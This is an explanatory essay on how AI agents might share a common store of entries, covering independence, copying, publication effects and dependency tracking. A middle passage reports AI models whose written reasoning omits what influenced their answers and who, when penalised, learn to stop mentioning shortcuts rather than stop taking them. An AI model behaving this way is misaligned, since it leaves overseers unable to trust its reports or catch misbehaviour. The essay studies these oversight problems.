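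Participants in the group that shared throughout reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the group that never shared. Part of this difference came from the prizes, since half the money in the sharing group went to people whose earlier code the winners had used. AI workers wouldn't drop out because of a smaller prize, so they might not lose as much variety as these programmers did. But Boudreau and Lakhani could not fully separate the effect of lower effort from that of reading each other's code.

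They also ran each arrangement only once, because they wanted large groups, and they warn that the higher quality they found with sharing may not generalise. Bridge reports don't come with scores, so if a sibling of the ninth worker posted a confident but wrong load figure, no software would give it a low score such as 11 out of 100.

### Three people and 25 cities

The contest compared sharing throughout with sharing from halfway. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), people instead switched repeatedly between working alone and seeing each other's work. They worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route through 25 cities.

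People worked in groups of three. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes in every round. In others, they saw them in every third round, starting with the fourth, and in the rest they never saw them.

| | Every round | Every third round | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which someone found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |

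Groups whose members saw each other's work every third round found the shortest route significantly more often than groups that always shared, after adjustment for differences such as the map and people's ability. They also found it slightly more often than people who worked alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Their average route was better than that of people working alone and about as good as that of groups that always shared. Intermittent sharing therefore kept the benefit of learning from others without reducing the chance of finding the shortest route.

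People with the best route in their group improved too, although they had no better route to copy. A longer route can contain a good stretch that the best route lacks. After two rounds of working apart, the others' routes contained more of these stretches than they did in groups whose members saw each other's work all the time.

In a second set of trials, Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with one click. This improved the average route, but people tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes. The three kinds of group now found the shortest route about equally often, in 38% to 39% of trials, so breaks no longer gave a clear advantage. Easy access to their own earlier answers discouraged people from exploring, much as constantly seeing other people's answers did.

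This is a problem for a shared store, which is supposed to keep everything. The experiment also did not test problems in which each person held different facts. The researchers expect breaks to help only when exploring is worthwhile and when part of one solution can improve another. Workers filling in a table of repair dates, for example, would gain little from them.

### Laboratories of AI agents

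In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave groups of AI agents a shared archive of research reports. Each group, called a "laboratory", had agents in roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. A laboratory could search the archive, run experiments and upload its own report, which other laboratories could read immediately. The search returned the reports closest in meaning to the query.

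The laboratories had to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. The model initially scored 70.2%. A single laboratory wrote 40 reports in sequence, reading five of its own earlier reports and five ordinary research papers for each one. Its best method raised the score to 78.2%. According to Schmidgall and Moor, agents that could read earlier reports improved more than agents working in isolation.

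Several laboratories sharing the archive scored about 79.8%, a relative gain of 13.7% over the starting point. They solved eight more problems out of 500 than the single laboratory did. They also reached their score faster but used more computing, so some of the gain may have come from making more attempts rather than from reading each other's reports.

The single laboratory was reading its own work, so its improvement came from a kind of memory. The improvement does show that agents can build on written reports without talking to whoever wrote them. But the score probably overstates the progress. When a laboratory tries many methods on one test and reports the best, part of that method's lead is likely to be luck or a good fit with those particular problems. The best method also improved results on other tests, by an average of 3.3%, compared with 11.4% on MATH-500.

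The archive had the same advantage as the programming contest, because a laboratory could run a method and measure its accuracy before building on it. Being able to test methods made the experiment a favourable case for sharing among agents, so it does not show how well they would do with reports they could not test.

### One false entry, many readers

A worker who relies on other people's entries also takes on their mistakes. Suppose each entry in the bridge store has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A worker whose answer depends on three entries then has a 14% chance of relying on at least one false entry (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.14). If the answer depends on an entry from each of the eleven siblings, the chance is 43%.

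The false entry can then spread. If the fourth worker posts the wrong steel grade, the ninth will use it to compute the load, and the tenth will use that load to estimate the cost of strengthening the bridge. Someone writing a summary may repeat the grade. A later reader then sees three entries that agree with the fourth worker's and might count them as confirmation, though they all rely on one reading of an old repair record. Correcting the original entry does not correct the others, unless the store lets people trace which entries used it.

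Shared entries can also expose mistakes if readers have their own evidence. Programs in Hearsay-II could often correct each other because they could compare an entry with the recording or the grammar. Similarly, a worker on the bridge who had tested a steel sample could challenge the fourth worker's entry. Workers who know about the steel only from the store can repeat the entry but not check it, however many of them read it.

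The experiments on people differed in this way. The programmers could see the score of any code they copied, and the people planning routes could see the length of each route. The researchers found wrong answers spreading within clusters in the attack problem, where people saw only what their contacts believed.

### Answering first and reading afterwards

Workers can keep the benefit of independent answers by writing their own before they see anyone else's. Software can enforce this by hiding the others' conclusions from each worker until that worker has posted. Everyone can then read the other answers and revise their own, and the store keeps both versions. In the example of the nine workers, a vote on the first answers would still be right 90% of the time. Agreement among the revised answers would be weaker evidence, since some workers might have followed the others.

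The trials by Bernstein and colleagues are the best support for working alone before sharing. People who worked alone for three rounds and then saw each other's routes did better than those who shared from the start. But they went back to working alone after each look, so the result supports alternating between working alone and sharing more directly than it supports working alone only at the start. Evidence from the TopCoder contest is mixed. The group whose members worked alone for the first week had the highest median score, but its best program scored 83, against 100 for the group that shared throughout. It also had only half as much time to build on each other's code.

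A simulation study, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), gives a more precise reason for delaying copying. It distinguishes copying a better solution from collaborating, in which people combine different perspectives to find solutions none of them would have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently. In one version, group members collaborated for some of ten rounds and copied for the rest. If everyone was connected to everyone else, a single round of copying at the end was enough to bring them all up to the level of the best member, while copying earlier risked making them agree too soon. The study therefore supports late copying, but it also supports early contact, which a rule of complete silence would prevent.

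Shore and colleagues suggest a compromise that fits the bridge better. To search as widely as possible, people should share raw facts freely but keep their working theories to themselves. The fourth worker would then post the repair record as soon as it found it, while the ninth would keep its load figure private until the others working on loads had produced theirs. Shore and colleagues did not test this rule. Gowers asked the Polymath mathematicians to do the opposite, and they posted unfinished theories, though they could judge each other's arguments for themselves.

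Facts and theories can be hard to separate, because people's theories influence which facts they look for. Shore and colleagues point out that nobody trying to find a better coating for an electronic device is likely to look up the sugar content of fruit. The fourth worker might also leave out the steel grade because its theory is that the engineer needs only the repair dates.

If each worker holds a different piece of the information, the first answers may all be wrong, and voting on them would be useless. The ninth worker's first load figure, for example, would assume the stronger steel. This does little harm if the ninth then reads the repair record and restarts the calculation, but the trials with saved routes suggest that people may stay too close to an answer they already have. With AI workers, the parent could give the corrected steel grade to a fresh copy of the ninth that has not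 seen the first figure, then compare the two results.

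## Whether being on the record changes what people and models write

A store that keeps every worker's first answer is useful only if workers still write what they think when they know it will be kept. The fourth worker on the bridge, for example, might leave its doubts about the repair date out of the store. If people speak freely to each other because nobody is keeping a record, the store might not capture the talk it is meant to replace.

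### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the main US interest rate. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, including the chair, and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks all discuss the rate, but only 12 of these 19 people can vote at any one time.

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had also typed up nearly everything and kept the transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and later agreed to do the same with new ones.

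Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan told Congress that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee needed to try out half-formed ideas and change their minds. He feared that if they expected the record to be published, it would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The change makes a good natural experiment because it surprised the members and did not arise from their own concerns about how they debated. Researchers can compare what members said when they thought outsiders would never read it with what the same people said after the change.

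### Less disagreement

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether publishing debates made committee members less willing to disagree. Their model assumes that members care about their careers, and so about how able they look to outsiders. A similar model in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) shows why even honest disagreement can look bad.

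Suppose a committee has two members, and outsiders think each has a 50% chance of being competent. A competent member always judges the economy correctly, while an incompetent one is right half the time. Two competent members never disagree, so if outsiders see a disagreement, at least one member must be incompetent. The chance that either member is competent then falls to about 33% for each. If they agree, it rises to 60%. Both members therefore look better if they hide their disagreement, even though discussing it might have helped them find the right answer.

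The data came from Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, who used the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to code whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Meade and Stasavage found evidence that publication had reduced the incentive to dissent. Swank and colleagues give the counts for voting members in the four years on either side of 1993:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
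|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| … by governors | 17 | 5 |
| … by Reserve Bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Votes against the decision | 35 | 13 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Meade's article originally put the rate for voting members at 28% over the whole period, but she later corrected it to 11.8%. The counts in the table give 11.6%, so the error doesn't appear to affect them.

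Members were already keeping some of their disagreement out of public view before 1993. In 27 of the 48 cases in the first period, a member who had spoken against Greenspan's proposal then voted for it. The Fed published the votes, but as far as the members knew, the discussion would stay private.

### More homework and fewer questions

Comparing two periods cannot show that publication caused the change, because the economy and the ways economists talked about it also changed. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used a stricter comparison and looked for benefits as well as harm. (This is a different Hansen from the one who studied consultancies.)

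The researchers analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposes a policy and the others respond, with less chance to prepare. Software counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. It also sorted the vocabulary into 40 topics, which let the researchers measure how widely a member's remarks ranged and how closely they matched everyone else's.

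On average, members used more numbers after 1993 in both parts. In the policy discussion they also spoke at greater length but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions. That looks like people reading prepared remarks, but the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may explain part of the change if it removed short interruptions.

The researchers therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a newer member's ability, so publication should affect that member more. Their equation is

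*y*<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + η*E*<sub>it</sub> + φ*P*<sub>t</sub>*E*<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>,

where *y* is a measure such as the number of questions member *i* asks in meeting *t*. The term α<sub>i</sub> allows for that member's usual habits, and δ<sub>t</sub> for anything that affected everyone at that meeting, including the editing, if it treated everyone alike. *E* is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, *P* is 1 after the change and 0 before it, and ε is the remaining variation. The important number is φ, which shows whether experience began to make a different amount of difference once members expected publication.

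For questions in the policy discussion, φ was 0.026. This means the number of questions a newer member asked fell by about half a question per meeting (20 × 0.026) relative to a member with 20 more years of experience. That is a large change because members asked few questions to begin with. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993.

| | Average change, all members | Extra change for newer members |
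|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |

Newer members also covered a wider range of topics when they presented their views on the economy, which suggests they had done more research. In the policy discussion they kept to a narrower range and chose topics more like those of members who agreed with Greenspan. When the researchers ran the same analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost none of these differences, so newer members were probably not already changing in these ways.

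The evidence that newer members in particular became less willing to disagree is weaker. It relies on disagreement estimated statistically from the topics people discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded disagreements instead, the difference between newer and more experienced members was in the same direction but not significant.

The researchers measured influence to weigh the extra preparation against the conformity. Their method was similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues later discuss the same topics, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. Newer members gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

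Newer members could score higher on this measure without anyone listening to them. If they simply talked more like everyone else, their topics would match what colleagues said at the next meeting. That is less likely to explain the gain within meetings, because the measure there starts with the economic discussion, where newer members' topics had become more varied. The study measured what members talked about, not whether they set better interest rates.

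In the bridge example, both effects could occur together. If the workers know that strangers will read their entries, the fourth may look for an invoice to confirm the date of the repair. The ninth may check its arithmetic more carefully but hesitate to ask whether the engineer is right to trust the drawings.

### Meetings before the meeting

Greenspan also predicted that members would settle matters in private beforehand and use the official meeting to announce their decisions. Swank and colleagues argue that this happened. They cite the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who describes a real exchange of ideas at the board's meeting the day before the FOMC met, and prepared presentations at the FOMC meeting itself. Colleagues told Meyer that the presentations had been more spontaneous before the Fed decided to publish the transcripts.

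Spoken disagreement fell by 71% among governors but by only 29% among Reserve Bank presidents, who did not attend the board's discussions. This is what one would expect if the governors had moved their arguments to those discussions. But private discussions cannot explain the whole change, because the presidents, who had fewer chances to talk privately with Greenspan, also changed what they said. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except the chair, their main results became stronger.

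A shared store could have the same problem. If the bridge workers can also send each other direct messages, they may argue there and post only their conclusions. The store would then look complete but lack the useful discussion.

### Curtains in a phone factory

The Fed's members changed what they said when they expected outsiders to read it. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, tested what happened when factory managers could see less. The plant, in southern China, belonged to the world's second-largest maker of mobile devices. Its managers could already see across whole floors, and everyone wore a hat whose colour showed their job.

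Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers. Their new colleagues taught them faster ways to work, but told them not to use these when a manager was near. For example, the official method for attaching barcoded covers to circuit boards was to label and fit them one at a time. Workers instead labeled a whole batch of covers first, which one of the students estimated was at least four times faster. One line's whiteboard showed 240 units every hour, whatever the line had produced.

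The workers explained their better methods to each other but not to managers. They kept quiet because explaining a method to a manager took time and might get them into trouble for breaking the rules, not because they were hiding laziness. They received a fixed wage per shift, so they earned nothing extra by finding a better method.

Bernstein returned with two more students and a plan to make the lines even more visible. Then a worker told one of the students that her line could be much more productive with curtains all around it, and Bernstein decided to test her idea. He chose two production lines at random, each with a day and a night shift, and kept them behind curtains for five months. This gave him four groups to compare with the 28 on the other lines.

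| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output rose by 24.0 units an hour on the curtained lines and fell by 0.9 on the others, a difference of 24.9 units, or about 12%. Estimates that adjusted for differences between individual lines were lower, at 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7% to 8%. Output also rose on the night shift, which believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, so the workers were probably not just responding to special attention. However, the experiment had only two curtained lines, both in one factory.

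With the curtains up, computers still recorded each line's output, managers could still walk in, and engineers still came when a line stopped. Inside, workers could see more of each other's work because they no longer had to hide it. They learned each other's jobs and put up screens showing the line's true output, while the whiteboard outside still showed the smoothed figures. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement and people came to find out how the lines had done it.

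Workers attributed the gain about equally to three things: they could fix small problems immediately, they could try out ideas before having to defend them, and they were interrupted by fewer people. Interruptions have little to do with whether anyone keeps a record, so a curtain that blocked visitors but not cameras might have had some of the same benefit.

### Who is reading

The two studies changed what different people could see:

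| Audience | Fed after 1993 | Lines behind curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow workers | Heard everything, as before | Saw more than before |
| Superiors | The chair heard everything, as before | Saw the output but less of the method |
| The public | Could read the discussion after five years | Saw nothing, as before |

Neither study suggests that people hold back because colleagues doing the same work can see what they write. Fed members had always spoken in front of each other, and the factory workers shared their tricks freely with everyone on the line. When workers on the same task read each other's entries, the harm is more likely to be that they copy each other than that they hide things.

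For a human group, this suggests letting workers read each other's rough work while the person who assigned it sees only measured results and finished entries. The bridge workers could then question each other's assumptions without appearing to complain to the engineer. But someone investigating a mistake later may also need the rough work. If it is kept for that purpose, the workers may write with that future reader in mind from the start, as the Fed's members did even with a five-year delay.

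### What training rewards

A former president of the St. Louis Fed, quoted by Hansen and colleagues, said that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more moderately. An AI worker that stops when its task ends has no reputation to build over a career, so it lacks this reason to be careful.

Training could produce similar behaviour in another way. Developers often have a model write many answers, score them using a person or another model, and adjust the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. If the grader gives higher scores to confident, tidy entries, the model will learn to write them, even when the work behind them is poor. Checking the calculations as well will teach the model to get them right, so whether training encourages careful work depends partly on what the grader can check.

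The Fed's members changed their behaviour when they learned about the transcripts, but a model forms its habits before it starts work on the bridge. It might therefore write the same polished entry even if the engineer promised not to read it, though the human studies cannot show whether it would. If it did, giving AI workers a private area would help less than the curtains did, and making them write in the open would also do less harm.

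### Written reasoning as a record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a store could keep this text next to each entry. This may not fix the problem seen at Microsoft, where bug records often left out the reasons for a decision, because a model's written reasoning can also leave out what actually led to its answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers can ask the same question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert chose answer B. If the model reliably switches to the hinted answer over many questions, the hint is probably responsible. Researchers can then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. AI developers have reported that it often does not. They have also found that the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that the final answer would not, so they treat it as useful but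 incomplete evidence.

Scoring a model's written reasoning can make it less useful. If a model loses marks whenever it writes that it is taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. A grader who sees only the text cannot tell which it has learned. Similarly, workers in the factory learned to perform the official method for managers when they were watched more closely.

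On the bridge, the ninth worker might read a sibling's load figure, adopt it, and then write a calculation that arrives at the same number. The store's log of what the ninth worker read would be better evidence than that calculation, because the worker doesn't write the log. The log would show that the worker had seen the figure, but not whether the worker had relied on it. To find out, the engineer could run fresh copies of the worker several times with the entry and several times without it, which can't be done with a human committee. If the answers differed consistently, the entry had affected them, regardless of what reasoning the worker wrote down.

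### Sharing internal states

In some research since 2025, agents communicate without text. A language model turns each token it reads into long lists of numbers and keeps some of them so that it can refer back to earlier text. Normally, one model has to convert its current state into words to communicate with another, which then turns those words back into numbers. In the newer systems, one agent passes some of its internal numbers directly to another or puts them in a memory that both can use.

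Researchers who have built systems in which agents share their internal states report more accurate answers on standard tests than when agents exchange text. They also report faster responses, because the agents generate fewer words. Accuracy may improve because an internal state can retain information that the text leaves out. If the fourth worker is unsure whether a smudged date is 1961 or 1967, it may write only "1961", but its internal state might preserve some of the doubt, and the ninth worker could take that into account.

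A memory of this kind is a shared store, but people cannot read it. Suppose a model keeps 2,000 numbers per token in each of 30 layers. A 200-word entry of about 270 tokens would take up 2,000 × 30 × 270 = 16.2 million numbers. No single number stands for the steel grade or the date, and only the model that produced the numbers, or another model that developers have matched to it, can use them.

Such an entry could still be recorded but not reviewed. Bernstein describes two ways groups keep their work private. They can put up a barrier, such as a curtain, or work in full view using a code that outsiders do not understand. Shared internal states have the same effect as a code, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

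The engineer could ask a model to translate an entry into words, but would then have to trust the translation. Requiring the fourth worker to post a written version next to the numbers would not fully solve this either, because the ninth worker would have computed the load from the numbers, while the reviewer would be checking the text.

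## Whether a reviewer can check a single entry

A store that keeps only plain text avoids this problem, but even a full history doesn't make an entry easy to review. If the ninth worker could read the whole store, its load figure may depend on any earlier entry.

### Forty entries

Suppose the bridge workers post 40 entries one after another, and reviewers want to check each entry against everything its author might have used. Nothing comes before entry 1, one entry comes before entry 2, and 39 come before entry 40. The reviewers therefore have to read earlier entries

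0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39 = (40 × 39)/2 = 780 times.

If each author used only three earlier entries, or all of them where fewer than three existed, entries 1 to 3 would need 0, 1 and 2 readings, and the other 37 would need three each. The total would be 3 + (37 × 3) = 114 readings.

If each entry has 200 words and a reviewer reads 240 words a minute, 780 readings take almost 11 hours and 114 take about an hour and a half. The gap widens as the store grows. With 80 entries, the totals are 3,160 and 234 readings.

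The larger total applies if each entry has a different reviewer, or an AI reviewer that starts each check with no memory of the last. One person with a good memory could read the 40 entries once, in order, but would still have to consider whether any of the first 39 had misled whoever wrote the last one. Often somebody needs to check only one entry, such as the load figure that determines whether the tram line goes ahead, and has to read either 39 earlier entries or three to do it.

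Checking a single entry takes a lot of work in Han and Zhang's blackboard system, because each agent reads the whole board before it writes.

The three entries behind a load figure may themselves depend on other entries. The reviewer of the load figure can take the three as given and check only whether the figure follows from them, because other reviewers are checking each of the three against its own inputs. Together, the 114 readings cover every step.

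### Citing, logging and enforcing

A reviewer can learn which entries a worker used in three ways, and they give different amounts of assurance.

| Method | How the reviewer gets the list | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Cited entries | The worker lists what it used | Whether the worker left something out |
| Logged read set | The store records what it showed the worker | Which of those entries affected the answer |
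| Enforced read set | The worker gets the listed entries and cannot open any others | Whether the worker needed something that was not on the list |

Suppose the ninth worker opens ten entries, including another worker's estimate that the bridge can carry another 60 tonnes. It then does its own calculation, citing three entries for the dimensions of the spans, the grade of the steel and the choice of safety margins. Two safety margins would be reasonable, and the worker picks the one that gives 60 tonnes, perhaps without noticing why it seemed better.

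A reviewer who reads the three cited entries will find nothing wrong, because the calculation follows from them. From a log, the reviewer could learn that the ninth worker had also opened the sibling's estimate, but would then have to read all ten entries and guess how each might have affected the calculation. If the ninth worker had received only the three cited entries, it could not have seen the estimate, and the reviewer could rule out the estimate's influence.

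A log will also have gaps if the store records only which entries a worker opened. A search page may display the first line of an entry that the worker never opens, and a summary may repeat the figure of 60 tonnes. Enforcement has to cover these routes too, so that the log contains every piece of text from the store that the worker sees.

Even then, whoever chooses the list can influence the result. An engineer who has seen the estimate of 60 tonnes might pass on only the entries that agree with it. An honest engineer might leave out the repair record, and the ninth's figure would then pass its review even though it assumes the wrong steel. The reviewer can confirm that the figure follows from its inputs, but someone who knows more about the bridge has to judge whether those inputs were enough.

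In a tree of consultations, each worker is isolated and can read only what it is given. A shared store could get much of the same benefit by separating the search from the answer. One copy of the ninth worker could read any entry and propose a short list. A fresh copy would then receive only that list and calculate the load. The first copy could still choose a one-sided list, but the reviewer would know every entry the second copy had seen.

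### Fixed inputs

It is hard to control or record what a person knew when writing an entry. An engineer who heard a colleague's estimate over lunch cannot forget it on request, and no log would include the conversation. With an AI worker, software assembles the text the model receives for each run, and a new copy has no memory of earlier tasks unless the software gives it notes. The shared store can save the exact input, model version and settings, so a reviewer can later rerun the step, several times if the answers vary.

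A model also uses what it learned in training, which is not in any read set. The ninth worker might fill a gap in the drawings with a typical strength for steel of that period, and that figure might be wrong. Other copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, and a reviewer might too. The engineer could require every fact in a calculation to come from a listed entry, which would make such gaps easier to see but would not reveal a shared habit of reasoning badly about old bridges.

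If two workers can search the web, edit the same spreadsheet or save files in the same folder, one can also affect the other through these tools, without posting anything in the store. An enforced read set therefore has to include what each tool returns, and the software has to block any tool whose results it cannot record.

### Versions and support links

A list of inputs is useful later only if the entries on it have not changed. Suppose the ninth worker uses an entry that gives the weaker grade of steel, and somebody then edits that entry to give the stronger grade. A reviewer who opens the entry the next day will think the ninth worker made a mistake.

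The store can prevent this by saving each correction as a new version, with its own number, author and time, and keeping the old one. Each entry also has support links to the versions it relies on, much as links in Hearsay-II connected a phrase to the words beneath it. These links can cover fewer entries than the read set, since the ninth worker may have read ten entries and relied on only three.

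Fixed versions also prevent circular support. Suppose a summary takes the grade of the steel from the fourth worker's entry, and the fourth worker later edits that entry to cite the summary as confirmation. Each now seems to support the other, and both could stay in place after the repair record behind them was found to be wrong. If a link can point only to a version that already exists, the links can't form a circle, because the entry's new version depends on the summary, the summary depends on the entry's old version, and the old version depends on the repair record.

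### Withdrawing an entry

Links between entries make it possible to find everything that depends on a mistake. Researchers call this truth maintenance, and it goes back to work Jon Doyle did as a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in 1979. In the survey *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) credits Doyle more with the idea of giving this job to a separate module than with any particular technique. The problem-solving programs then don't need to record the reasons for each belief. Doyle later called it "reason maintenance" because the method works for anything a system computes from something else, not only for beliefs.

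Suppose the bridge store contains these eight entries:

| Entry | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A repair record from 1961 lists weaker steel | An archive document |
| 2 | The spans have certain dimensions | The original drawings |
| 3 | The middle spans contain the weaker steel | 1 |
| 4 | The bridge can carry another 60 tonnes | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | The track and a tram weigh 75 tonnes | The manufacturers' figures |
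| 6 | The bridge needs strengthening | 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Strengthening will cost £2 million | 6 |
| 8 | 9,000 cars cross the bridge each day | A traffic count |

An archivist then discovers that the repair record belongs to a different bridge, and the fourth worker withdraws entry 1. Entry 3 has no other support, so the software marks it as unsupported. Entry 4 depended on entry 3, entry 6 on entry 4, and entry 7 on entry 6, so the software marks those too. The workers who wrote the four marked entries get a notice to look at them again. Entries 2, 5 and 8 are unaffected, so nobody has to reread them.

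An unsupported entry may still be true, because the bridge may need strengthening for some other reason, which the software cannot check. The ninth worker has to redo the calculation with the stronger steel. If the result shows that the bridge can carry another 90 tonnes, a new version of entry 6 will record that it needs no strengthening.

Suppose a laboratory had also tested a sample from the middle spans and found the weaker steel. The store records this result as entry 9, and entry 3 has a second support link to it. When the fourth worker withdraws entry 1, entry 3 still has support from entry 9, so entries 3, 4, 6 and 7 all stand. A program that simply followed every link forward from entry 1 would have wrongly flagged all four.

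A reviewer can also follow the links to find entries that agree only because they copied one source, since their links all lead back to the same repair record.

The software can work out these consequences when somebody withdraws an entry, or it can prepare for every possible withdrawal in advance. Johan de Kleer's version of truth maintenance prepares in advance by storing, next to each conclusion, every minimal set of starting points that would support it. Entry 4 would have two sets, {1, 2} and {2, 9}. To check whether it is still supported without entry 1, the software only has to look for a set that does not contain 1.

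The number of these sets can become very large. If a conclusion needs ten findings and each has two independent sources, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to support it. McAllester explains that de Kleer's method can need exponential time and memory, while the simpler method takes time proportional to the total size of the recorded rules, if they have a suitable form. De Kleer's method still does better in some applications, where the sets stay small. The simpler method is probably enough for a store like this one, where withdrawals are presumably much rarer than new entries.

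The simpler method follows one recorded step at a time and can miss a conclusion that depends on two steps together. Suppose that under one rule the bridge needs strengthening if the asphalt stays, and under another it needs strengthening if the asphalt is removed. A person would see that the bridge needs strengthening either way, but the software would not reach that conclusion until it had information on whether the asphalt stays.

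### Links between sentences

Truth maintenance was designed for logical rules, but AI workers write their entries in ordinary sentences. The benchmark *NAQD-Env* (2026) found that models hardly ever notice for themselves what a withdrawn entry affects. It put three models, each with three different prompts, through 350 scenarios in which a premise failed and the model should have withdrawn whatever depended on it. The models withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one of the 3,150 attempts matched the correct response completely. This is a good reason to have software trace which entries depend on a withdrawn one.

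Somebody has to record the links the software needs, though. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks conversations and can identify exactly which claims depend on a withdrawn premise, but only if those dependencies are on record. In the safety margin example, withdrawing the sibling's estimate would not flag the ninth worker's figure, because the ninth had not cited it. The store could treat every entry in the read set as a possible support, but then withdrawing any one of the ten would raise an alarm. With an enforced list of three, the possible supports and the cited ones are the same, or nearly the same.

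A model can also try to infer the links from the text, as the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) does. The paper notes that two earlier repair systems require writers to declare dependencies and report which record has failed, and that ordinary conversation includes neither. A shared store has an advantage here because it can reject an entry without links.

Getting people or models to report a failure is harder. The archivist might post a note about a different bridge without realising that it undermines entry 1. *TRACE* (2026) separates explicit withdrawals, which its software applies directly, from implied ones. For implied withdrawals, one program lists many pairs of statements that might conflict, and another checks each pair against the original observations. Two statements don't conflict just because they share a topic. A later conversation about trains does not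 cancel a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination can cancel a recommendation that depended on the old destination.

It is uncertain how much all this improves the final answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied truth maintenance to the memories of AI agents. In their running example, an agent has a memory about a hotel, a claim based on that memory and a decision made using the claim. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. The software marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as only of historical interest. A similar memory that does not depend on the hotel stays active.

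On 300 questions, the full system gave 3 wrong answers, compared with 11 when the researchers switched off the step that passes changes along the links. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had also supplied the links themselves, and every case used the same short chain of three memories. In a store with longer chains, a stale entry could do more damage, but the software would also have more chances to get a link wrong.

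Once the affected entries are found, they still have to be redone. *MemShift* (2026) compares systems that find these entries with the software that rebuilds a program after a programmer changes one file. Marking the affected parts works well there because rebuilding is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. A language model that redoes a load calculation for a new steel grade may also change the wording, rounding or safety margin, and a reviewer then has to separate those changes from the effect of the new steel.

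### Deleting entries to save reading

Some designs remove entries so that workers have less to read, as Han and Zhang's cleaner agent does with redundant messages. If the cleaner deletes a message after the ninth worker has used it, a reviewer can no longer see what that worker saw, and links to the message from later entries would break.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) shows that a store that can only keep or delete an entry has a problem even without a reviewer. Suppose the fourth worker has withdrawn the 1961 repair record. Half of the later questions ask which steel is in the bridge now, and half ask what changed. If the store deletes the entry, it fails the questions about what changed. If it keeps the entry and treats it like any other, it fails the questions about the present. Suppose it keeps such entries with probability *p*. It then gets a share *p* of the questions about the present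 wrong and a share 1 − *p* of the others, so its average error is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½,

whatever *p* is.

The solution is to give each entry a status, so that a withdrawn entry can disappear from workers' normal view but remain available to anyone who asks about the past or reviews an old calculation. Wang and colleagues' system works this way. Storing text uses few resources compared with having every worker read it, so a cleaner could hide messages instead of deleting them.

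### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Even if a store has perfect versions and links, its entries may never be checked. Wikipedia offers some evidence about how well open checking works, because it keeps a full history and has many readers who are free to correct it. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had deleted after discovering that they described invented people, places and events.

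Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have patrolled new articles. They look at each one and either mark it as legitimate or flag it as suspicious. They are quick. They get to 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax lasted between this first check and the moment when somebody flagged it:

| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
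|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |

About one in a hundred hoaxes lasted more than a year. Detection slowed sharply after the first hour. A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of surviving at least another year, and the longer it lasted, the less likely it was to be caught.

The likely reason is that nobody is responsible for checking an article after the patrollers have. Readers did see the hoaxes, and twenty-four of them had more than 10,000 views each before anyone exposed them. Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to be caught a little sooner, but the relationship was weak. An article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, even passed Wikipedia's review for "good article" status and kept that status for about five years.

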